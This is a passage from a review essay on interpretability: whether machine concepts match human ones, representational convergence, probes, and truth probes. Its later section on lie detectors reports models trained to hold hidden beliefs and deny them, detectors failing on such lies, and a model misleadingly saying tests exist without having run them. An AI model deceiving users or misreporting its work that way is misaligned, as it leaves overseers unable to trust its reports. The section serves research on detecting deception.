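Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that the possible distinctions inside a model outnumber the ones people can describe. Let Z be the set of all internal states a model could be in. A property such as "the sentiment unit is above 0.5" picks out some of these states, so we can treat every property as a subset of Z. A description is a finite string of symbols in English, mathematics or computer code. We can list all possible strings, starting with the shortest and putting those of equal length in alphabetical order, so there are no more descriptions than whole numbers.

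If Z is infinite, no such list can cover all its subsets. To see why, choose a different state for each description on the list and call these states z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on. Then define

S = {zₙ : zₙ is not in the subset that description n picks out}

S can't be the subset that the first description picks out, because exactly one of the two contains z₁. It can't be the subset that the second picks out, because exactly one of them contains z₂. The same reasoning applies all the way down the list, so no description on it picks out S. This is Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, and it shows that

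number of descriptions ≤ number of whole numbers < number of subsets of Z

Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so Z is finite, and we could describe any subset of it by listing its members. But the list might be far too long to use. A set of N states has 2^N subsets, so a single unit stored as a 16-bit number, which has 65,536 possible values, has 2^65,536 subsets of values. Fewer than one in a million of these subsets has a description shorter than 65,516 bits, or about 8,000 characters of text.

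This proves that undescribed sets of states exist, but not that any model uses one. Nearly all the subsets are arbitrary collections of states that have nothing in common. The same argument applies to the possible readings of a thermometer, and nobody thinks thermometers have concepts that humans can't translate. Pierucci and colleagues grant that most of these subsets are not representations, and that only experiments can show whether trained models use any that lie beyond human concepts.

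The argument may be even less relevant than they suggest. If a state passes their first test, researchers can write down a procedure that detects it, and "whatever this procedure detects" is itself a finite description. The indescribable subsets therefore can't include any state that researchers could identify this way. People might still not understand the state, but counting descriptions doesn't measure understanding. The argument also doesn't produce a subset that every language must leave out. We could always add a word for S, although the enlarged language would then leave out something else.

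### Explanatory optimism

Some researchers hope that people could understand any concept a machine uses, given plenty of time, good explanations, memory aids and other tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this conjecture explanatory optimism. Its strong form is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligent system, provided that the system's knowledge falls within a certain class of complexity. Its weak form is that they can understand most of it.

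It therefore rules out something stranger than a xeno-representation. A person who has no adequate concept for a state now might acquire one later. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask whether models rely on concepts that no explanation could ever convey to a human.

They say they give no arguments that the conjecture is true, but they compare it to a result about computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory, and perhaps any mind that can explain things in general can understand whatever a similar mind understands. But simulating something is different from understanding it. With enough time and paper, a person could work through every multiplication in a language model and still have no idea why it gave its answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a related point about compression. A good explanation condenses what it explains, but a zip file also condenses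 data, and it is not obvious that this helps anyone understand the data. For the conjecture to hold, descriptions of what models do must therefore be understandable to people as well as short.

The conjecture is also hard to test, because nobody has yet defined the class of complexity. If the class meant "whatever humans can understand", the conjecture would be true by definition. The weak form has a further problem, because people could understand 99% of what a model does and fail to understand the 1% that matters most.

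Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that interpretability research needs at least the weak form to be true, and that a convincing case against it should make researchers consider changing direction. This may overstate the stakes, because researchers could still locate, monitor and alter states they couldn't interpret, as Pierucci and colleagues propose. Someone who thinks reliable correlation is enough might need nothing more.

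### What would count as evidence

An optimist could point to cases in which people came to understand a state that had baffled them. For example, researchers might isolate a state that affects a model's behaviour but that nobody can label. Someone would propose an explanation, and people who had read it would try to predict when the state would be active on new inputs and what changing it would do. The researchers would have to choose states at random from those that matter most to the model's behaviour, or they might study only the ones that were easy to find with human labels. The grandmasters' improvement supports optimism somewhat, but only about concepts that passed the teachability filter.

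The strongest evidence for an untranslatable concept would be a state inside an AI system that other machines could learn to recognise and people couldn't. Suppose a second AI system learned to predict when the state would be active from a few hundred examples, while experts who studied the same examples for months did no better than chance. The second system's success would show that the state follows a learnable pattern, which people's failure to label the state would not show on its own. Researchers would also need to check that people could learn a familiar concept from examples presented in the same way, to rule out poor teaching as the reason the experts failed.

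Even this would not prove that humans could never understand the concept, because someone could still find a good explanation after any number of failed attempts.

That explanation might come from another model. Pierucci and colleagues mention natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in words and then try to reconstruct the activations from the description. A good reconstruction shows that the words carry information about the activations. But the system might be using ordinary words in a way that only machines can follow, as Gemma seemed to do with "lack". Davidson's Saturnian raises the same problem, and only a test on human readers could rule it out.

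## How far human and machine concepts coincide

People understand ordinary words differently, which makes them an inconsistent test of a machine's explanations. We need to know how far people share concepts with one another before we ask whether a machine shares them.

### How much people agree with one another

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked roughly 1,800 Americans questions like whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each participant compared one target word, either an animal or an American politician, with every possible pair from a list of nine others. Participants answered each of the 36 resulting questions twice and repeated their first answer 88% of the time, so they weren't guessing.

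The researchers then used a statistical model to sort people into groups with similar answers. The model was biased toward few groups, but it added one when that explained the answers better, after allowing for how often individuals contradict themselves. With samples of up to 100 people per word, it found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group ranged from 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians.

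A sample of 100 people will miss rare variants. To estimate how many, Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to work out how many species a survey has missed. Its simplest version is roughly

estimated total = groups found + f₁² / (2f₂)

where f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ is the number with two. If a sample contains 10 groups, of which four have one member and two have two, the estimate is 14. With a refined version of this formula, the estimates went as high as about 50 variants for a single word.

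People were mostly unaware of this variety. On most questions they guessed that about two-thirds of other people would agree with them, whatever the true figure was. Even people who gave an answer that almost nobody else gave usually thought they were in the majority. People who overestimate how much their neighbours share their understanding of a word may well make the same mistake about a chatbot.

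Marti and colleagues report that two random people agreed on 50% of the judgements on average, and on as few as 33% for some words. With two possible answers, two random people would agree about 50% of the time if opinion were evenly split, and 58% of the time if 70% of people chose the same answer (0.7² + 0.3²). The 33% must therefore measure something other than simple agreement.

The groups differ in their conceptions of a finch, but this doesn't show that they disagree about which birds are finches. When comparing a finch with a whale, one person may have been thinking of body size and another of flight. Content varies too, though probably less. Marti and colleagues cite the linguist William Labov's finding that people draw the line between cups and bowls in different places. According to *Avoiding Conflict*, the philosopher Diego Marconi accepted that experts and laypeople know many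 words differently but thought that everyone knows a word like "spoon" in much the same way. His view of words like "spoon" is harder to believe if people differ this much over "finch".

If sharing a concept required having the same conception of it, most pairs of people would not share it. A fairer standard is that a machine's conception should differ from people's no more than theirs differ from one another. The choice of whether to compare the machine with individuals or with an average still matters, because the average of several groups may not describe anyone.

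### Comparing two tables of similarities

A person has no equivalent of a model's unit 37, and two models may store the same information in completely different units. Researchers get around this by comparing relations between items. They draw up a table of how similar each pair of items is for a person or model, draw up another for a second person or model, and compare the tables. Here is an invented example with one person and two models:

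| Pair | Person (0–10) | Model A (0–1) | Model B (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finch and robin | 9 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Robin and penguin | 6 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Finch and penguin | 5 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Penguin and whale | 4 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Robin and whale | 2 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Finch and whale | 1 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

One method is to correlate each model's column with the person's. The correlation is 0.87 for Model A and 0.79 for Model B, so Model A looks more human.

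Another method is to compare each animal's nearest neighbour. For the person, a penguin is most like a robin, but in Model A it is most like a whale. Each of the other three animals has the same nearest neighbour in both tables, so Model A scores 3 out of 4. Model B looks more human by this measure, scoring 4 out of 4, because it ranks the pairs exactly as the person does, even though it treats finches and robins as nearly identical and every other pair as almost unrelated.

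With more items, researchers usually compare several neighbours at once:

overlap = average over all items i of |Nₖ(i) ∩ N′ₖ(i)| / k

Here Nₖ(i) is the set of the k items nearest to i in one table, and N′ₖ(i) is the corresponding set in the other. The better measure depends on what we want to know. A doctor who wants a model to find the past patients most like a new one needs the model to get the nearest neighbours right. If she also wants to know whether those patients are similar enough to be a useful guide, the distances matter too.

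### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as neural networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a good enough model of either should recover what casts them.

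Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that those that did well on more tasks were also more alike. They then compared image models, which processed only photographs from Wikipedia, with language models, which processed only the captions. They checked whether photographs that an image model placed close together, such as one of a lighthouse and one of a harbour, had captions that a language model also placed close together. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its placement of the captions matched the image models' placement of the photographs.

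They suggest that a model that must do many tasks has fewer workable ways to represent the world. They also give a mathematical argument for one family of training methods, which teach a model to recognise which observations tend to occur together. The ideal result of such training is

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

so two things count as similar if they occur together more often than chance would predict. If photographs and captions both recorded everything about the same events, these probabilities would be identical for both, and the two models would end up with the same table of similarities. Colour gives some support to this idea. Huh and colleagues derived distances between colours from how often they appear together in images, and from language models. Both sets of distances roughly matched the way people perceive colours.

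Real captions leave out much of what an image shows, and some sentences, such as Huh and colleagues' example "I believe in the freedom of speech", have no obvious picture. More detailed captions produced a closer match between vision and language models, which is consistent with their argument that missing information limits the match. They also acknowledge that models may be converging partly because researchers try to build systems that perform like people.

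The match between language and image models reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, meaning that they shared an average of 1.6 of every ten nearest neighbours. With 1,024 pairs of photographs and captions, unrelated models would score about 0.01 on average (10/1,023). The result is strong evidence of some shared structure, but most of the neighbours were still different.

### What remains after calibration

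Larger models can look more alike even if their representations are unrelated. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons. First, measures that compare the whole structure of two representations pick up chance matches when the models have many units and researchers test few items. On one popular measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), the expected score for unrelated representations grows roughly in proportion to the ratio of units to items. Second, researchers tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives two 12-layer models 144 chances of a good match and two 40-layer models 1,600.

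To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right photographs. They found the best match between layers again, repeated this many times, and set a threshold, τ, that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. The calibrated score is

calibrated score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. Suppose a pair of small models scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a pair of large models scores 0.46 with a threshold of 0.325. Both have a calibrated score of 0.20, so the larger models are no more alike.

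Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of language and image models. Before calibration, CKA scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability. Afterwards this fell to 0.45, while the correlation between nearest-neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. The models did not agree on the distances between neighbours, which makes them resemble Model B more than Model A. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, in which models converge only on which things are near each other. A correlation of 0.45 still leaves room for some wider convergence, and they claim only that good evidence for it is lacking.

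*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap compares small neighbourhoods and ignores distances, whereas CKA compares the whole structure and depends on distances or similar quantities. The paper introduces a measure that covers the whole structure but ignores distances. It joins all the items into a single tree whose links have the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that two trees share. In the example above, the person's tree links finch to robin, robin to penguin, and penguin to whale, and Model A's tree has two of those three links.

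After calibration, the proportion of shared links generally rose with model size, as did neighbour overlap. When You and colleagues also required the distances on the shared links to match closely, about 5% of the agreement remained and the trend with size flattened. The same happened to the neighbour measure. They conclude that models converge on which items are related, at both small and large scales, but much less on how far apart the items are.

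Their tree partly reflects local structure, because it always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links make up at least half of the tree, which may partly explain why the two measures had a correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. You and colleagues acknowledge that the tree captures only one kind of global structure. The language models in the photograph comparisons date from 2023 or earlier, so we can't tell from these studies whether the trend continues in today's much more capable models.

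### Agreement with people

Two models may agree with each other but not with people, perhaps because the models learned from the same websites or have similar designs. Pierucci and colleagues point out that independently trained models could even converge on a distinction that people can't adequately describe.

Agreement about similarity also doesn't show what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures like those used to support the Platonic hypothesis can't resolve the disjunction problem that Dretske faced. If two models place photographs of robins near photographs of finches, they might both be responding to the birds or to the branches behind them. The paper suggests looking at how models use their representations in tasks.

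Psychologists have a simple way to compare models with people directly. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes an experiment in which people saw photographs of three objects from a list of 1,854 and picked the odd one out. The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. If the third object is a table, tomatoes and milk go together because both are food, but if it is wine, milk may go with the wine instead. The human data now include 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025).

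Researchers can turn these choices into a list of dimensions with a method called SPoSE (sparse positive similarity embedding). It gives each object a score of zero or more on each dimension and adjusts the scores until they predict people's choices. For objects i, j and k with lists of scores xᵢ, xⱼ and xₖ,

P(k is the odd one out) = exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ · xₖ) + exp(xⱼ · xₖ)]

The method pushes most scores to zero. Each dimension therefore applies to a limited set of objects, which often makes it easy to name.

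*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study in which Du and colleagues applied this method to judgements by people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, and obtained 66 dimensions for each. People could readily interpret some of the models' dimensions, such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern". The models' dimensions matched the human ones well, and they also matched activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories, such as faces and places.

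This is good evidence that these models could sort everyday objects much as people do. It is weaker evidence that their internal states are organised in the same way, because a chatbot trained on a lot of text about how people classify things could give humanlike answers without relying on the same distinctions elsewhere. Applying SPoSE to both people and models may also make their dimensions look more alike, since the method fits the same kind of structure to both.

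Researchers can also infer a model's choice of the odd one out without asking it. They calculate how similar its internal representations of the three objects are, and treat the object outside the closest pair as its choice. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) applied this method to LLaMA3-70B, a language model from Meta. The model's choices matched people's less often than the estimated limit of 67.67%, which is based on how often people agree with one another about the odd one out. Random guessing would match a third of the time.

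LLaMA3-70B diverged from people on dimensions that depend on how things look. The people had seen photographs, while the model had only text, so the divergence may reflect the model's lack of visual information more than how it would sort things if it could see them. A fair comparison would give both the same information. Comparing many models would also help to separate the traits of one model from those of models in general. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) compares 77 models, using 35,000 judgements from each.

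The human data cannot show whether a machine resembles any particular person. The average participant made about 380 of the 4.7 million judgements, and SPoSE combines them all. A model could match the combined pattern perfectly and still sort objects in a way that no individual does.

### When two agents' concepts must be translatable

Experiments can show that two systems agree on particular items, but Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent's concepts must be translatable into another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who explain their observations with latent variables, which are quantities they infer rather than observe directly. For example, Alice might use temperature to explain her measurements of two separate parts of a container of gas.

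Call the two observations X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell make three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂ in the same way.
- They assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- Each agent's latent variable, Λ, fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂. Anyone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁.

They call the last assumption mediation and write it as

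P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers exactly when hers also satisfies a condition called redundancy. This means that she could work out its value from either observation alone:

Λ_Alice = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas comes close to being one. We can determine it from any reasonably large part of the gas, and once we know it, we learn almost nothing about the molecules in a distant part from the detailed motion of the molecules in another.

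Given the value of Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both always equal Alice's variable, and two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. Alice's variable therefore has only one possible value for each value of Bob's. Redundancy is also necessary to guarantee a translation. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, so Alice must be able to work out her variable from each observation alone.

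The argument works in one direction even if Alice's variable doesn't mediate between X₁ and X₂. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the two halves of a film review, and either half is enough to reveal the writer's attitude. If a machine's variables fully explain the connection between the halves, they must determine the attitude. But the attitude doesn't determine the machine's variables. If the first half mentions a shark, the second half probably does too, so the machine's variables must also contain information about the film. People could therefore recover their own concept from the machine's variables, but they couldn't recover all of those variables from their concept.

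These conditions may fail in practice, and the assumption of equal predictions seems the most likely to fail. An AI that forecasts something better than people do makes different predictions about it. The theorem could still apply to other observations on which the AI and people agree, since it doesn't require agreement about everything. It also allows small departures from mediation and redundancy, but not from equal predictions. Wentworth and Lorell say in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* that their first attempt to relax this requirement didn't work.

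The other conditions can fail too. A machine might divide its data differently from how people would. Wentworth expects agents to agree at least on which events are near each other in space and time. This is plausible for physical objects but less helpful for a legal argument. Some observations also have no natural latent. If only the last line of a review reveals that the praise was sarcastic, nobody can work out the writer's attitude from the first half.

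Wentworth and Lorell tested the idea on a standard set of measurements of about 150 iris flowers. They ran the same clustering program twice from different starting points, producing two sets of group labels. Each set contained about 1.57 bits of information. Knowing a flower's label from one run left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its label from the other, so the labels were nearly translatable. This is an easy case, because both runs used the same program and the same four measurements of each flower. Wentworth and Lorell concede that such clusters are too simple to capture the meanings of most everyday words.

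Even if all the conditions hold, the theorem proves only that a translation exists. The translation might be an enormous table that matches each value of Bob's variable with a value of Alice's. The agents would still have to find it, and a person might not understand it.

### Whether researchers find overlap because they look for it

Pierucci and colleagues argue that the evidence makes machines look more human than they are. Probes and TCAV start from a human category, so they are good at finding human concepts in a model but would rarely find anything else. Sparse autoencoders don't start from human labels, but researchers often judge their features by whether people can name them. The concepts found this way are therefore a biased sample of what models represent, and xeno-representations could be missing only because existing methods don't detect them.

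This objection applies most strongly to the odd-one-out studies. The researchers chose objects that people already have names for, and people also named the resulting dimensions. A model could sort tomatoes and tables exactly as we do but use unfamiliar distinctions when it processes computer code or protein sequences.

The objection applies less to the studies of convergence between models. Neighbour overlap compares whole patterns of activation without labels, so it could detect agreement on distinctions that people don't make. But the studies used Wikipedia photographs with captions that people had written for other people. The theorem about natural latents doesn't depend on a sample, although researchers who apply it could introduce the same bias by testing only variables they already understand.

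A better experiment would base its questions on similarities found in the models. Researchers could collect ordinary inputs from across a model's uses, including code and scientific data, and find items that several independently trained models place close together. They could then ask people to pick the odd one out from sets of two such neighbours and one unrelated item. If people regularly failed to pair the neighbours, the models would share a similarity that people don't recognise. The participants would have to include experts in the material, because a non-programmer might miss a similarity that is obvious to any programmer.

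## When a reliable correlation stops being reliable

A machine's category can match a human category almost perfectly on one set of cases and poorly on another, even though neither category has changed.

### The cases on which two categories differ

Here is an invented example. A bank wants to warn customers about scam messages. People count a message as a scam if its sender is trying to cheat the reader. The bank's classifier has learned a slightly different category, messages from strangers that ask for money. The two categories agree on most messages and differ on a set we can call D. It contains honest requests from strangers, such as charity appeals, and scams that don't mention money, such as a friendly first message from someone who plans to ask for it later. The rate at which the classifier agrees with people is

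agreement = 1 − P(D)

where P(D) is the share of messages that fall in D. If D makes up 2% of the messages in the bank's test, agreement is 98%. Scammers then learn to leave money out of their first message, and D grows to 40% of the messages that customers send in for checking. Agreement falls to 60%, even though the classifier works exactly as it did before.

A larger test of the same kind wouldn't have prevented this. If the bank had checked 1,000 messages and found no disagreement at all, it could have been 95% confident that D made up less than about 0.3% of messages like those in the test. That puts no limit on D's share of a different mix of messages. To get a limit, the bank has to know how much the mix can change. If no kind of message is more than r times as common in use as in the test, then

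P(D) in use ≤ r × P(D) in the test

In the example, r is at least 20, because D rose from 2% to 40%. The bank might be able to estimate r if the only change were in the season or the age of its customers. It can't easily do so when scammers are trying to get past the classifier, because they will look for messages in D.

If the two categories agreed on every case, D would be empty and no change in the mix of cases could reduce agreement. The categories would then have the same extension, meaning they would apply to exactly the same things. Requiring reliable correlation over every possible case is therefore nearly as demanding as requiring a shared concept, so the two views differ most over cases that nobody has tested.

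### Grue and gavagai

In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that a record of agreement settles little by itself. He invented the word "grue". Given some future date, a thing is grue if someone examines it before then and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second claim implies that emeralds first dug up after the date will be blue.

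Goodman pointed out that whether a colour word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the category is artificial. Someone who grew up with "grue" and with "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise". Goodman thought that we are right to prefer "green" because people have a long history of making successful predictions with it. A neural network has no such history with our words. It learns some patterns more readily than others, but we can't assume that these are the patterns people find natural.

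In 1960, W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word might mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and a stage of a rabbit's life, so any scene that fits one translation fits the others. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first she would have to translate the word for "same", and Quine argued that she could adjust that translation to suit any of the three translations of "gavagai".

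Grue is a problem for anyone who relies on a machine, because "green" and "grue" eventually apply to different things. Gavagai is less of a problem. A farmer with an alarm that goes off exactly when there are rabbits in the lettuces doesn't care whether the alarm represents rabbits or rabbit parts. The difference could matter if the farmer combined the alarm's category with another concept, such as number, because a count of rabbit parts would be much higher than a count of rabbits.

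### What a probe can learn by itself

Probes raise a further difficulty, because a probe that predicts a property accurately may have learned much of the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to check. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model of the time. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 and trained the probes to predict those labels. A word kept its label wherever it appeared, but the labels meant nothing, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which label went with which word. They then calculated

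selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units predicted parts of speech most accurately, but it predicted meaningless labels almost as well. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how ELMo organises grammar. Hewitt and Liang note that if activations preserve everything about the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Harding's measure of information does not avoid this problem, because it counts whatever the best possible probe could recover.

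Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probes may have been more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to recognise from it.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control tasks measure only the probe. These tasks give each word a random label, and the activations contain information about the word, so a high score may partly reflect the activations. The paper's own method scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective of the methods compared, although another test had suggested otherwise.

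Researchers still use selectivity, but a high value doesn't show that a representation encodes the property in question, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes it to. A control task can reveal that a probe has memorised its answers, but not that it detects a different property that happens to coincide with the right one. In the bank's test, a probe that detected requests for money would seem to detect scams, no matter how high its selectivity was.

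### Lie detectors that failed on the word "not"

Researchers who try to detect lies have repeatedly run into this problem. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, using sentences like "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Alan Turing invented the power loom". They hoped to compare a model's beliefs with its output. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the work on LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta. They trained probes on several topics and tested them on another, so that a good score would suggest a general representation of truth. On scientific facts, the probes were right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer.

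Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the same probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. A probe that was unaffected by the word "not" would have scored about 18%, because it would have been right about a negated sentence only when it was wrong about the original. So the probes seem to have detected the negation sometimes but often missed it. The researchers then trained new probes on the affirmative version of every test sentence and on 550 negated sentences about companies. These probes still classified only 53% to 60% of the negated facts correctly.

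Better training data would help, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt it would be enough. To train a probe for truth, researchers need sentences they can label confidently. Nearly all such sentences are easy to verify, and the true ones are usually also in textbooks and widely believed. A probe that detected "true and easy to verify" would score very well, but it would differ from a probe for truth on disputed or obscure claims, where people would most like a lie detector. Researchers can't label those claims, so in this case much of D lies outside any test they could build.

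Researchers can remove some of these alternatives. For example, they can use common misconceptions to separate what is true from what people believe. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) accept that negations are easy to add, but expect other properties that coincide with truth to be harder to remove.

Another method avoids labels altogether. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". A probe gives the first sentence a probability p⁺ and the second p⁻, and training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of

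(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a sentence and its negation. The second is small when the lower probability is close to 0, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Burns and colleagues reported accuracies often above 80% on other models and data.

When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on LLaMA, the probes met both conditions very well, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At one layer, they gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01. They had learned to detect negation. A more careful method might prevent this particular mistake, but consistency can't single out truth. For any sentence x and any property P,

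Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

So a probe for "true and commonly believed" is just as consistent as a probe for "true".

### How newer probes cope with new kinds of lie

According to Williams and colleagues, Marks and Tegmark later built new datasets to address the failures on negation and used interventions to check that the model's outputs depended on what they had found.

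A newer explanation of why truth probes fail is that some of them track what the model believes rather than what is true. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) describes probes trained on true and false claims and then applied to a model's own answers. The probes' outputs could differ from the facts, but they helped predict whether the model would take an answer back. If this explanation is right, what counts as a probe's failure depends on what people use it for. Failing to flag a model's sincere mistake would be a failure for someone who wants to check facts, but not for someone who wants to catch lies.

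*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight existing probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. The researchers collected 8,916 responses from three models and had people review them. Many of the probes failed, particularly when they compared correct and incorrect answers given under the same instructions to play a character. This comparison is more revealing because, if every false answer came from a conspiracy theorist and every true answer from an ordinary assistant, a probe could succeed by detecting only the character.

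An actor who says something false on stage isn't lying, so it isn't obvious what a lie detector should do here. But people who use a probe to find false statements need to know whether it will classify whatever the character believes as true.

In a second study, *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared lies that models are prompted to tell with lies that come from training. A model trained to say something false may have come to believe it, or may repeat it as a reflex, so they trained 13 models to have hidden beliefs or habits that affected their other work. One model took its user to be a woman. It used feminine forms when it translated the user's account of a trip to the bakery into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

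Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tested three lie detectors that don't read the model's written reasoning. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Random guessing would score 0.50.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
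| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which gave this detector an advantage.

The probe on the answer could still partly distinguish lies from honest answers. Given one of each, it gave the lie the higher score about 75% of the time, compared with 91% for prompted lies. Much of its fall to 0.52 probably came from the cut-off, which the researchers had set using ordinary conversations. A new cut-off might recover some of the loss, but people would need known examples of the lies they were trying to catch in order to choose it. An earlier paper's result also depended on the cut-off. It reported that a similar probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly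 flagging 1% of honest ones, but the 96% figure fell to 73.2% when Cooney and colleagues corrected a mistake in how the paper's released code set the cut-off.

Training wasn't the only cause of the failures. When the researchers used prompts instead of training to produce the same lies about the user's gender, the first and third detectors did little better than chance, so this style of lie was already too unfamiliar for them to detect. The probe on the reply to "did you lie?" still scored 0.85 on the prompted lies, which suggests that training caused its failure.

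Even a perfect lie detector would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false. For example, a model asked whether it has tested a program might reply, "The tests are in the folder", when the tests are there but it has never run them. A detector for false statements would not flag this reply, although people trying to detect deception would want it flagged.

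### What interventions add

As with Othello-GPT, researchers need interventions to find out whether a model uses what a probe reads. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with a man whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. Whenever the uncle says a share will rise, the nephew predicts it will fall. The nephew's forecasts are excellent and depend entirely on his uncle's advice, but they are not his uncle's beliefs, because the uncle doesn't act on them. We should look at what the uncle buys to find out what he believes.

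Menon and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on small models of artificial languages, then tested them with interventions. Some features closely tracked a property of the input, but changing them hardly affected the model's output. Someone who had labelled those features from their correlations alone could have predicted when they were active but would have misjudged their effect on the output.

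An intervention that has no effect is hard to interpret, though. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns in its title that removing a single direction "is not a necessity test". The model may also hold the same information in other directions, and a probe retrained after the removal may still find it. Researchers can also remove too much. Williams and colleagues report Harding's argument that one popular method, which repeatedly removes whatever a linear probe can use, can't distinguish the property researchers have in mind from a confounding one. If truth and common belief are correlated in the data, removing one is likely to remove much of the other.

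A more ambitious method, causal abstraction, tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Given the text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a good language model continues with "Juana". One possible algorithm first determines whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA, then chooses the name that completes the pattern. Here the order is ABBA (Juana, Kristi, Kristi, Juana). Researchers look for a part of the activations that stores this order, replace it with the corresponding part from an ABAB sentence, and check whether the network now outputs "Kristi". The proportion of such swaps that produce the predicted output is called interchange intervention accuracy.

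Since the order may be spread across many units, researchers first transform the activations h with a reversible function φ. They swap some of the resulting values and then transform everything back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with some values swapped)

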